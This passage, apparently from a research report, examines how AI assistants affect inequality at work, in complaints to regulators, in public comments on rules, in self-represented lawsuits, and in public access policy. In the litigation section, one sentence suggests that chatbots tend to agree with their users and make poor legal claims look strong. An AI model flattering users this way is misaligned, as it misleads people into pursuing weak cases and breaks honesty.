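The Argentine result applies where everyone can use the assistant. When Cruces and colleagues provided it and a short tutorial, 81% of less educated participants and 86% of more educated ones used it. Use at work is far less equal. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43% of American workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less.

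Unequal use of AI can widen the gap between more and less educated people, even though AI narrows it among those who have the tool. Suppose 43% of the more educated and 10% of the less educated had the assistant, and users in each group gained as much as their group did in Argentina. The more educated group's average would rise by 0.43 × 0.834, or about 0.36, and the less educated group's by 0.10 × 1.242, or about 0.12. The gap would grow from 0.55 to 0.78.

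With those gains, AI narrows the overall gap only if less educated people are at least two-thirds as likely to have it (0.834/1.242 ≈ 0.67). This is only an illustration, because the survey and the experiment cover different countries and education groups. But it suggests that an employer who gives all staff an assistant and a short lesson could narrow a gap that voluntary use would widen.

### Earlier experiments

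AI also usually narrowed the gaps between workers in the first wave of workplace experiments, which tested models that are now well out of date. Cruces and colleagues summarise four of these experiments, on customer support (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond), consulting (Dell'Acqua and colleagues), writing (Noy and Zhang) and programming (Zheyuan Cui and colleagues).

| Work | People | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
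|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents, by 30% to 34% |
| Consulting | 758 consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | The weaker half, by 43%, against 17% for the stronger half |
| Professional writing | 444 graduates | 40% less time, 18% better quality | People who had done worst without AI |
| Programming | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

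The writing percentages come from Barr. The consulting figures apply only to tasks that the AI of the time did well. On those tasks, a 43% gain for the weaker group and a 17% gain for the stronger group would erase a lead of up to 22% (1.43/1.17 ≈ 1.22).

### When stronger workers gain more

Other studies found that AI helped the people who were already ahead. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions to open-source projects by 160,097 programmers. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States.

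Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American programmer's output at different times. Programmers who went from using no AI to using it for 29% of their code made about 3.6% more contributions per quarter. Senior programmers accounted for the whole increase. Their contributions rose 6.2%, while early-career programmers showed no significant change. The newest programmers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%, so lack of use doesn't explain the difference.

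This conflicts with the three field experiments on programmers, in which less experienced people gained more. Those experiments assigned access to the tool at random, so they isolate its effect better. Daniotti and colleagues measured real use over several years, but programmers chose when to use AI. If senior programmers turned to it when they started big projects, AI would seem to have made them more productive even if it had not. Counting contributions also leaves out their quality. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers understand AI-written code faster and notice its mistakes sooner, which would explain why heavy use did little for beginners.

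In Kenya, Otis and colleagues tested an AI business adviser in a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of such studies, the adviser raised revenue and profit by more than 15% among owners who had started above the median and lowered them by nearly 10% among the rest. These effects widened the gap between the two groups.

The stronger owners were more likely to make changes that suited their own business, while the weaker ones more often followed generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, even when it didn't suit theirs. This result is especially relevant to pay because it concerns the money people made rather than a grade for their work.

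### How AI can narrow a gap and then widen it

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI at work. Seven found that AI narrowed gaps, and the three on entrepreneurship, debating and investment analysis found that it widened them. Benzell and Myers explain the difference by treating a job as a combination of tasks, only some of which AI can do.

In the simplest version of the model, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks. Being good at one task is therefore worth more to someone who is good at the other. Workers hand a task to AI only if AI does it better than they do.

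Suppose Ines has a skill of 9 at both drafting and checking, Callum has a skill of 4 at both, and each person's output is the square root of the product of their two skills. Ines produces 9 and Callum produces 4. AI can draft but can't check.

| AI's drafting skill | Ines produces | Callum produces | Difference | Callum's output as a share of Ines's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
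| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 67% |

Until AI drafts better than Ines, only Callum benefits, and the gap between them shrinks. After that they both use it, and each improvement adds more to Ines's output because she is better at checking, so the gap eventually exceeds the original one. Benzell and Myers warn that an experiment showing less inequality today may not predict the effect of a better model. Cruces and colleagues think their own result could also weaken or reverse as AI improves.

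How bad the reversal looks depends on the measure. Benzell and Myers use the difference in output, which grows again. Callum's output as a percentage of Ines's, which is closer to relative pay, rises from 44% to 67% and stays there. That percentage would fall again only if the two tasks depended on each other more than the square-root formula assumes, for example if a badly checked draft were worth almost nothing.

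The effect also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose instead that Ines drafts at 16 and checks at 4, so she produces 8, while Callum drafts at 4 and checks at 9, so he produces 6. An AI that drafts at 16 raises Callum's output to 12 and leaves Ines's at 8, so he overtakes her. An AI that checks at 9 raises Ines's output to 12 and leaves Callum's at 6, which triples her lead.

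Across the population, people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. In a long-running survey of Americans, for instance, maths and verbal scores on a college admissions test had a correlation of 0.61. But Benzell and Myers point out that firms tend to hire people of similar overall ability, so someone who writes worse than her colleagues probably does something else better. A trial inside one firm can therefore give a different result from a trial across the population, even with the same AI.

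The model fits much of the evidence. Early assistants were better than novices and worse than experts, and in the model gaps narrow in that range. By 2024, junior and senior programmers both used AI heavily, so the ability to check its code may have determined who gained. The model doesn't explain why weaker Kenyan business owners lost money, because workers in the model never use AI that makes them worse off.

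Nobody has settled whether AI assistance starts to widen gaps between workers, rather than narrow them, as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a translation experiment with older models, found that slower translators gained more from better models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut slower translators' time by 21.1% and faster translators' time by 4.9%. But those models may not have been good enough for the gaps to start widening.

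### Does practice with AI help?

Users of AI assistants still need to ask for the right thing and check the AI's work. If people learn both skills by using AI, early users could gain a lead at work. Anthropic (2026) looked for such an effect in conversations with Claude from February 2026, comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points between people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 points after the researchers also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

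Easier tasks therefore don't fully explain why longer-standing users succeeded more often. These users also went back and forth with Claude more and gave it fewer bare orders, so they may have learned to work with it better. But the people who signed up first may have been more skilled to begin with.

People who got poor results may also have quit. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, for an average of 60%. If 30 people from the weaker half quit, the average among those who remain is 64%, although nobody has learned anything. Departures alone could produce a difference as large as the one Anthropic found. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and the users might have disagreed.

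Even if practice explains all 4 points, that is small next to the assistant's effect in Argentina, where it raised the share of less educated people who found the root cause by 35 points. The settings are very different, but the results suggest that having an assistant matters more for ordinary office work than long experience with one. Instructions seem to matter more in bargaining, where a small advantage decides who gets the money.

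Better-paid work also uses more AI. In a later report, Anthropic found that a typical conversation on a task from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third, partly because users exchanged more messages with Claude. A usage limit would therefore tend to interrupt the most valuable work first, and firms that do such work have the most reason to pay for a higher tier.

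### From equal output to equal pay

Even if AI lets novices match experts' output, they may not earn what the experts did, because wages tend to fall when more people can do a job, as Autor and Thompson argue.

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, and 100 of them can analyse business problems well enough to earn $40 an hour. The other 900 earn $20 in jobs that anyone can do. The town's firms spend $4,000 an hour on analysts whatever the wage. An AI assistant now lets all 1,000 people do the analysis equally well. People move into the job until its wage falls to $20, which happens when there are 200 analysts.

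The pay gap has closed, because everyone now earns $20. The original analysts have lost half their pay, and the newcomers earn what they earned before. The firms get twice as much analysis for the same money. If firms wanted much more analysis, more people would work as analysts, but the wage would still end up near the wage for jobs anyone can do. Workers would gain mainly if those other jobs also paid more, or if the firms passed on their savings by lowering prices.

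Pay can also stay unequal after output becomes equal. The more educated Argentines still did better once they no longer had the assistant, and an employer may pay extra for someone who can answer a question in a meeting without one. Employers may also keep using degrees to decide whom to interview, especially if AI makes applications harder to tell apart. An experiment that gives everyone the same task can't detect either effect, and Cruces and colleagues say their results don't predict wages.

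### Earnings and first jobs

There is little evidence on employees' pay, and much of it concerns what people expect. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic began in April 2026, early-career workers reported that AI could do the highest share of their work and worried most about losing their jobs. The users who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about pay and job security. These users had chosen to use Claude regularly, and 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so their optimism may reflect who they are.

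The evidence on jobs is a little firmer. In July, Barr reported little sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made certain jobs harder for young people to get. In a speech at Yale in November, he repeated that few workers had lost their jobs to AI. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he also described signs that it was replacing labour in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers".

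This is compatible with the experiments in which novices gained most, because those experiments mostly studied people who already had the job. If support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, a company with the same number of customers needs about 13% fewer hours of work (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). A company that doesn't want to dismiss anyone can stop hiring until enough people have left. The novices it already employs would catch up with their colleagues, but those it would otherwise have hired would miss the experience that, in programming at least, may determine who gains from AI later.

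Companies may also hire more people if AI lets them charge less and win more customers. *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that Barr saw significant evidence of AI raising demand in some sectors and creating new occupations.

### Small firms and large firms

Unequal access between firms could affect workers who never choose an assistant for themselves. Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), a summary of speeches, gives Barr's figures for large firms, of which 33% used AI in 2023 and 79% did two years later. Barr worries that if only some firms can get the newest AI, productivity will grow more slowly at the others, and their employees will fall behind too.

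AI also makes it easier to start a firm. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined records of more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found that the number being started rose substantially after ChatGPT came out. Small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for all of the rise. Founders in places with a stronger AI presence had less experience and started with fewer shareholders and smaller management teams. The rise was concentrated in regions where more people had AI-related skills, so the new opportunities were unevenly spread.

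*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI led many more people to start businesses alone, without a matching rise in high-quality, growth-oriented ventures. Together with the results from Kenya, this suggests that AI makes it easier to become an entrepreneur but leaves large differences in how well entrepreneurs do.

### Do owners collect the gains?

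In the example of the town, the gain from AI went to the firms that bought the analysis. In his November speech, Barr raised the same possibility for the whole economy. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become a cheap commodity that helps small firms and spreads the gains widely. If a few companies dominate, much of the return could go to their owners. Barr presented this as a risk to prepare for, not as a forecast.

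In the July speech, Barr said domination is possible because developers with more data and computing power build better models, and AI speeds up the development of the next model, so a leader can extend its lead. But IANS reports that he also credited competition with keeping access relatively broad so far.

The labour share, roughly the share of business income that goes to pay, is a common measure of how income divides between workers and owners. In the United States it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level* (2026).

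AI can't have caused most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least 9 of the 13.4 points of decline since the peak therefore came before AI assistants existed. The share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, but one quarter is too short a period to attribute that drop to AI.

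Workers' total pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls, though owners' income then grows faster. When the share falls from 53.7% to 52.8%, total income has to grow by 1.7% to keep total pay the same (53.7/52.8 ≈ 1.017), and any growth beyond that raises total pay.

If AI added $100 to national income and the money were divided between workers and owners as it is now, owners would receive $47.20. If that were split in proportion to wealth, the richest tenth of households would get about $27.80 and the poorest half less than $1.40. Giving every worker the same assistant would not change that division. Wealth also passes to children more directly than skill with an assistant does, so the owners' share is the part of AI's gains most likely to last beyond one generation.

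## Whose political voice does a new technology strengthen?

Money helps people get heard by politicians, agencies and courts because it pays for lawyers, lobbyists and spare time. Radio, television and the internet changed what people knew about politics and how cheaply they could send a message. An AI assistant can also write the message, which helps people who couldn't have written one themselves and lets an organisation send thousands.

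### Radio, television and the internet

The best evidence that access to a medium can win people public money comes from American radio. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), the economist David Strömberg studied relief payments under the New Deal, the US recovery programme of the 1930s, when many homes still had no radio. Counties with more radio listeners got more relief, even after he allowed for poverty and unemployment. He argues that politicians do more for voters who are likely to hear about it. Unequal access to radio therefore led to unequal help from the government.

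Television made many Americans less politically active. Matthew Gentzkow's 2006 study, *Television and Voter Turnout*, compared areas of the United States that got television at different times. Turnout fell after television arrived, and Gentzkow estimates that this explains between a quarter and a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. People switched to television from newspapers and radio, which covered politics more, and came to know less about politics.

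The internet's effects were smaller or more mixed. In *E-lections* (2014), Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich used quirks of the old German telephone network that kept some places from getting broadband. Broadband slightly lowered turnout and didn't systematically help any party. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined data on the spread of mobile internet with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries. Mobile internet lowered approval of governments only where the internet was uncensored, and the effect was stronger where governments censored the traditional media. In Europe, mobile internet reduced the vote for governing parties and increased it for populist opposition parties.

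These studies mostly compare places, so they don't show whether richer or poorer citizens gained influence. Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady addressed that question in *Weapon of the Strong?* (2010), using a 2008 survey of Americans. Richer and better-educated people were more likely to contact officials, sign petitions and give money to candidates. The pattern was as strong online as offline, even among people with internet access. The participation gap between young and older adults was somewhat smaller online.

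Free email didn't give poorer Americans an equal political voice. Sending a message had become easy, but people still had to know whom to contact, believe it was worth the trouble and write something persuasive. AI makes the writing much easier and may help a little with the rest.

### Complaints written with AI

Complaints about banks and lenders suggest that AI can break the old pattern in which better-educated places make more use of a new technology. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, and estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text by late 2024. The share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates than was typical for their state and 17.4% in areas with more. But it was 18.2% in highly urban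 areas and 10.9% elsewhere, so the familiar gap between city and country remained. These figures describe neighbourhoods, and the people who complain may not be typical of their neighbours.

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, tested whether AI also gets people better results. They ran an AI-detection program on 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. After ChatGPT came out, companies gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3% of complaints that were probably written with AI and 39.9% of those that probably weren't.

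That difference could arise because AI users had stronger cases, so Shin and colleagues used two facts about each complainant's neighbourhood that predicted AI use but shouldn't otherwise affect the company's decision. These were the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home. They estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4.9 to 8.9. Neither fact predicted relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, which supports the method but doesn't rule out some other later change in those neighbourhoods.

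Three experiments with 1,010 people support the finding. Participants acted as complaint handlers and rated how likely they were to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited for style, with the facts unchanged, scored about 0.3 points higher in the first two experiments. The third used complaints of equal length, and the difference shrank to 0.17 points.

Shin and colleagues also infer that the people who took up AI were those who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can help weaker voices more. One customer's refund doesn't take away another's, so most of the gain should remain when everybody has an assistant. Some may be lost if handlers treat good prose as a sign of a good case, because they will probably stop doing so once all the complaints are well written, much as employers did with cover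 letters on Freelancer.com. At most about a tenth of complaints looked AI-written in the period studied.

The number of complaints may now matter more than their style, because somebody has to read them all. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, a second-hand report on a trade news site, reports a fivefold increase up to September 2026 and attributes it to ordinary people who finally had the tools to file. The article gives no starting date, so the figure is only a rough guide.

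### A fixed amount of attention

Officials can read only so many letters, so the strength of one person's political voice depends in large part on how much others write. Suppose a regulator's staff can read 1,000 letters a month carefully. A thousand people write in, and another thousand with equally good complaints don't, because they can't put them into words. Then everybody gets an AI assistant. Later a trade association uses AI to send 8,000 letters of its own. The staff can't tell the letters apart, so they read 1,000 at random.

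| | Letters sent | Chance that staff read a practised writer's letter | Chance for someone who couldn't write one before | Association letters read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Everybody has AI | 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The association joins in | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 800 |

Even when everybody has AI, as in the last row, the new writers have a better chance of being read than they had before AI, although the staff give them this extra attention by giving the practised writers less. Whether the new writers are better off depends on what the letters are about. If each letter concerns the writer's own bank account, a 10% chance of being read is better than none. If all the letters concern one proposed rule, four-fifths of what the staff read argues the association's side.

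Staff who notice the flood of messages won't keep choosing at random. They may give more weight to things AI can't mass-produce, such as a meeting, a call from somebody they know or proof of identity. People with lobbyists and connections already have most of these, so trying to filter out fake messages could put new writers at a disadvantage again.

Legislators' offices struggle to tell AI-written letters from human ones by reading them. In a 2020 experiment, researchers sent more than 7,100 US state legislators letters on six issues, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that the response rates did not differ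 on three of the issues. A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an aide can send one without anyone's vote changing. GPT-3 was far less capable than current models, which would probably close the small gap.

### Comments on proposed rules

US agencies normally have to publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before finishing the text. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million such comments to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When agencies added new provisions, they directly adopted the wording of 26% of the related comments.

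A well-argued comment can therefore change a rule, but it is much less clear that a large number of comments can. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read such comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many arrive. Campaigns have sent comments in bulk for years anyway. A 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, well before ChatGPT, drew about 25 million.

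Large comment counts attract news coverage, but some have been inflated. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that anyone submitting a comment on the government's website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, all of whom were added to the public total. In their test, one count jumped from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. In September 2026, the government stopped asking commenters how many people they represented.

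The number of comments probably matters more to a board whose members worry about public opinion. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 against a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times article reprinted by GovTech, reports that more than 20,000 opposing messages had arrived through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item. The consultant who ran the campaign did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

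The agency contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. Five replies can't show how many of the 20,000 were fake, and it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. The headline also makes too strong a claim about the vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action against such rules, and the consultant said almost 40 local governments opposed them. Still, the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides.

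The agency is now considering a system that checks whether commenters are human. This would stop comments from invented people, but a campaign can also recruit real ones. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people, which a neighbourhood group could hardly afford to do.

Influence over rules was unequal before AI, partly because few people can find the sentence that affects them in a 200-page draft. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They broke each rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a pollution limit. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Within a single rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was too weak to be sure of, and the agency was about as likely to revise an obligation that had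 supporters as one that had opponents. Fan and Yao conclude that inequality arises earlier, because some people have more means than others to identify and contest particular obligations.

AI could help a good deal here. The owner of a small garage could ask an assistant which parts of a waste oil rule apply to her, when she might otherwise have paid a lawyer to tell her. She would still benefit no matter how many other garages did the same.

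People who use an AI assistant to comment on a proposed rule should be careful about letting it decide what to object to. Spangher and colleagues asked AI models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with people's comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched something a real commenter had raised, and the models offered fewer specifics and less personal experience. Most models agreed most with government commenters, matching up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, matching as little as 26%. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't remove the skew. Users who explain their own problem would presumably get a more useful comment, but they would have to know what the problem was.

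Agencies can use AI too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that they group comments by the issues raised and count form letters only as a sign of public interest. In the example above, the association's 8,000 letters might then count as one argument. That would stop the association from outweighing other writers by volume alone, although organisations with engineers and economists would still find it easier to produce new arguments.

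### Going to court without a lawyer

Far more Americans now sue in federal court without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. Their share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year after it. They also filed 55% more cases per quarter after the release, while cases with lawyers fell by 3%.

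The timing is consistent with AI causing the rise but doesn't prove it. Cohen-Sasson therefore checked 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers for features typical of AI writing, such as sentences of very even length. Among complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the share with these features rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The complaints with these features cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win.

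AI may be better at adding citations than at setting out the facts a judge needs. It may also lead people to file weaker cases, either because filing has become easy or because chatbots that tend to agree with their users make poor claims look strong. Cohen-Sasson's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

More people can succeed even if the success rate stays low. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), a study by Levy and Shah found that about 20% of cases without lawyers settled before AI and 23% afterwards. Judges dismissed 60% before and 63% after, and plaintiffs won fewer than 1% in both periods. If those rates apply to Cohen-Sasson's numbers, where there are now 155 cases for every 100 before, settlements rise from 20 to about 36 and dismissals from 60 to about 97. Some of the extra settlements probably went to people who would not otherwise have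 gone to court, though a settlement can be very small.

The newcomers aren't mainly the poorest. People filing for the first time in the sample submitted 79.4% of the complaints that look AI-written and 70.2% of the others. But the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who got a fee waiver, which requires declaring that they can't afford the fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. As with earlier technologies, the people with the fewest resources seem to have gained less than their proportionate share.

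Judges' time is limited too. According to a research summary reprinted in Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*, the number of court record entries per court in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its pre-AI average by 2025. State courts, which hear nearly all of the country's cases, face the same pressure. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that in two California counties, more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI writing. If judges respond by reading such complaints more quickly, plaintiffs with strong cases and no lawyer will suffer most.

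Better drafting also does not change the rest of the process. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of about 150,000 eviction filings in Los Angeles in which researchers blamed "procedures built by lawyers for lawyers". A tenant with a good written answer from an assistant may still miss a deadline or misunderstand a hearing.

### What well-funded organisations can add

The opponent in these disputes often has AI too. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who proposes a publicly funded minimum of AI access, notes in Tech Policy Press that landlords hire lawyers, while tenants usually don't. He cites research in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time, so a tenant could in principle get excellent advice from AI. But large law firms are building their own systems. Kirkland, one of the biggest, plans to spend $500 million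 on an AI platform, according to a Reuters report he cites.

The contest formula used earlier shows how a tenant with a helpful assistant could still lose ground. Suppose the landlord's effort counts four times as much as the tenant's, which gives the tenant a 20% chance if both put in the same effort. If her free assistant doubles the effect of her effort and the landlord's better system triples the effect of his, his effort counts six times as much as hers (4 × 3/2), and her chance falls to 14%. Judges decide on law and facts as well as effort, so a real case would be less one-sided. A tenant who would otherwise have filed nothing and lost automatically is better off with any assistant that gets her answer in on time.

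Much of what people fear from large organisations hasn't happened yet, or at least nobody has documented it.

| Who | Documented | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy campaigns | One paid campaign sent over 20,000 messages through a platform that advertises AI | Agents that write a different letter to every official on every issue |
| Law firms | Large firms are building their own AI systems | Firms that bury opponents in filings |
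| Business lobbies | Research from before AI assistants found that business comments influenced US rules and other comments didn't | Agents that contest every obligation in every proposed rule |
| Political parties | An eight-week persuasion experiment had little effect | Personal persuasion on a scale that decides elections |

The forecast about lobbies follows fairly directly from the cost of drafting comments. Fan and Yao found 12,243 obligations in 29 proposed rules, an average of about 420 each. If a lawyer needs two hours to prepare a comment on one obligation, covering a whole rule takes about 21 working weeks. Agents could draft the comments in a day and leave the lawyer to check them. Ordinary people could use the same agents, but few have enough at stake in one rule to pay for them. The effect on the rules may be modest, however, because most of the revisions Fan and Yao found were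 to obligations nobody had commented on.

The forecast about elections has less support. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees took part, and the participants were more politically engaged than the average voter, so they may have been harder to sway. Even so, money spent on persuading voters through chatbots may achieve less than many people expect.

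A lobby can sway officials by changing what they believe voters want, without changing voters' minds. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, warned in the Los Angeles Times article that advances in AI can make it look as if people want things they don't. Residents can answer such a campaign by attending the meeting in person or online, as about 250 people on both sides of the Southern California proposal did, but only if they are free that day.

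## Which access policies could change the outcome?

A government that wants to narrow these gaps can give people a better assistant, make AI cheaper for everybody, limit what the best-equipped people use, or change the contests in which a better assistant gives an advantage. Better or cheaper AI mainly adds absolute gains, while limits and new contest rules mainly shrink relative gains and can destroy absolute ones. Most existing programmes started in 2025 or 2026, so their published results cover accounts and users but not yet what anybody learned or earned.

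### A minimum that the state pays for

Free tiers already give most people a minimum level of access, but the companies decide how good it is and can lower it at any time. If falling prices won't close the divide, as Wheeler argues, the obvious alternative is a public guarantee of at least a stated level of access for everyone.

In Tech Policy Press, Frazier proposes an access policy he calls the Token Floor. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the US Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified companies. Each American would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. The money would come from a levy on the revenue of the largest AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises phone and internet connections. Sam Altman has suggested giving every citizen a monthly share of a future OpenAI model, but Frazier prefers his own plan because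 Altman's would let one private company control everybody's access. Sharp and colleagues see a similar danger if a government buys from a single supplier, since it could get locked in and weaken competition.

The cost of giving every household a subscription depends mostly on the price of each one. The United States has about 132 million households, and a $20 monthly plan for each would cost $31.7 billion a year. Estimates of the number of households differ by a few million, which changes the total by less than a billion dollars. Bulk buyers pay far less than $20. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay $16.9 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, or roughly $1.80 per person per month.

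| Who gets a subscription | Monthly price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every household | $20 | $31.7 billion |
| The poorest third of households | $20 | $10.6 billion |
| Every household | $1.80 | $2.9 billion |

The estimate in the last row is probably too low. Suppliers set university prices expecting many accounts to sit idle and hoping to win customers for life. The estimate also covers only one person per household. Still, the gap between $2.9 billion and $31.7 billion suggests that the price the Treasury negotiates would matter more than any other detail of the scheme. The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion to $9 billion a year, about a quarter of the retail bill, and diverting that money would cut the internet subsidies that poorer people need before they can use AI.

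Spending $20 a month may also be too much for people who don't much want an upgrade. In the Stanford experiment described earlier, half of users would have given up chatbots entirely for a month for less than that. They already have free versions, so upgrading may be worth less to them than it costs. But those valuations were rising quickly, and they leave out any benefit to people who don't yet know what they could do with an assistant.

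Subsidies can also stop. The Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of about 23 million American households until its funding ran out in 2024.

### Why a minimum leaves a relative gap

A $20 allowance is plenty for questions about homework or a lease, but it would pay for only one to four runs of the AI research procedure described earlier. It would not be enough to hand a week's work to a team of agents, as a richer user could.

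Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, the idea that every citizen is entitled to AI agents because such agents help with almost any aim in life. Justice would then require that everyone can actually use an agent of sufficient quality, even if other people have better ones or more of them. A minimum below the frontier could meet that standard, but people worried about stratification have less reason to be content with it, at least where people compete for a fixed prize.

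The contest between Ines and Callum shows why. Suppose they compete for a prize worth 100 both this year and two years from now. Ines's assistant doubles the effect of her effort the first time and triples it the second. A basic model multiplies the effect of Callum's effort by 1.6.

| Callum's guaranteed minimum | This year | Two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% chance, nets 11.1 | 25% chance, nets 6.3 |
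| Today's basic model, never updated | 44% chance, nets 19.8 | 35% chance, nets 12.1 |
| Always four-fifths as good as Ines's | 44% chance, nets 19.8 | 44% chance, nets 19.8 |
| The same as Ines's | 50% chance, nets 25 | 50% chance, nets 25 |

The minimum recovers well over half of what Callum would otherwise lose this year, but if the law guarantees one particular model, he loses most of that gain over time. A law that keeps the minimum within, say, six months of the best public model would preserve his position much better. Legislators tend to write subsidies as dollar amounts, which don't follow the frontier in either direction.

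The same minimum does much more to increase absolute gains. In the earlier illustration, a model six months behind the frontier did nearly as well as the newest one on homework that takes an hour.

### Subscriptions for a whole country

Malta has come closest to setting a national minimum level of access to AI assistants. Anyone aged 14 or over who completes a two-hour course can have a free year of ChatGPT Plus or of Microsoft's paid assistant, according to Italpress' *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus to all adults after AI course*. Maltese citizens abroad also qualify. Min (2026) reports in *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens* that Malta became the first country to sign a partnership of this kind with OpenAI in May 2026.

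*More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (Malta Independent, 2026) reports that more than 29,000 people started the course within seven weeks. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to the Maltese news report *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* (Illum). Only about 6% of Malta's roughly half a million residents aged 14 or over had therefore earned the subscription. That is roughly twice the share of American households that pay for AI, but it is low for a $240 subscription that takes two hours to earn, so price isn't the only thing that keeps people from using a paid assistant.

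Nobody outside the government can judge whether the scheme is good value. The economy minister refused to publish the agreement, calling it commercially sensitive, and offered to show it to one opposition member in confidence. At the retail price, 32,000 subscriptions would cost $7.7 million, but the government presumably paid less.

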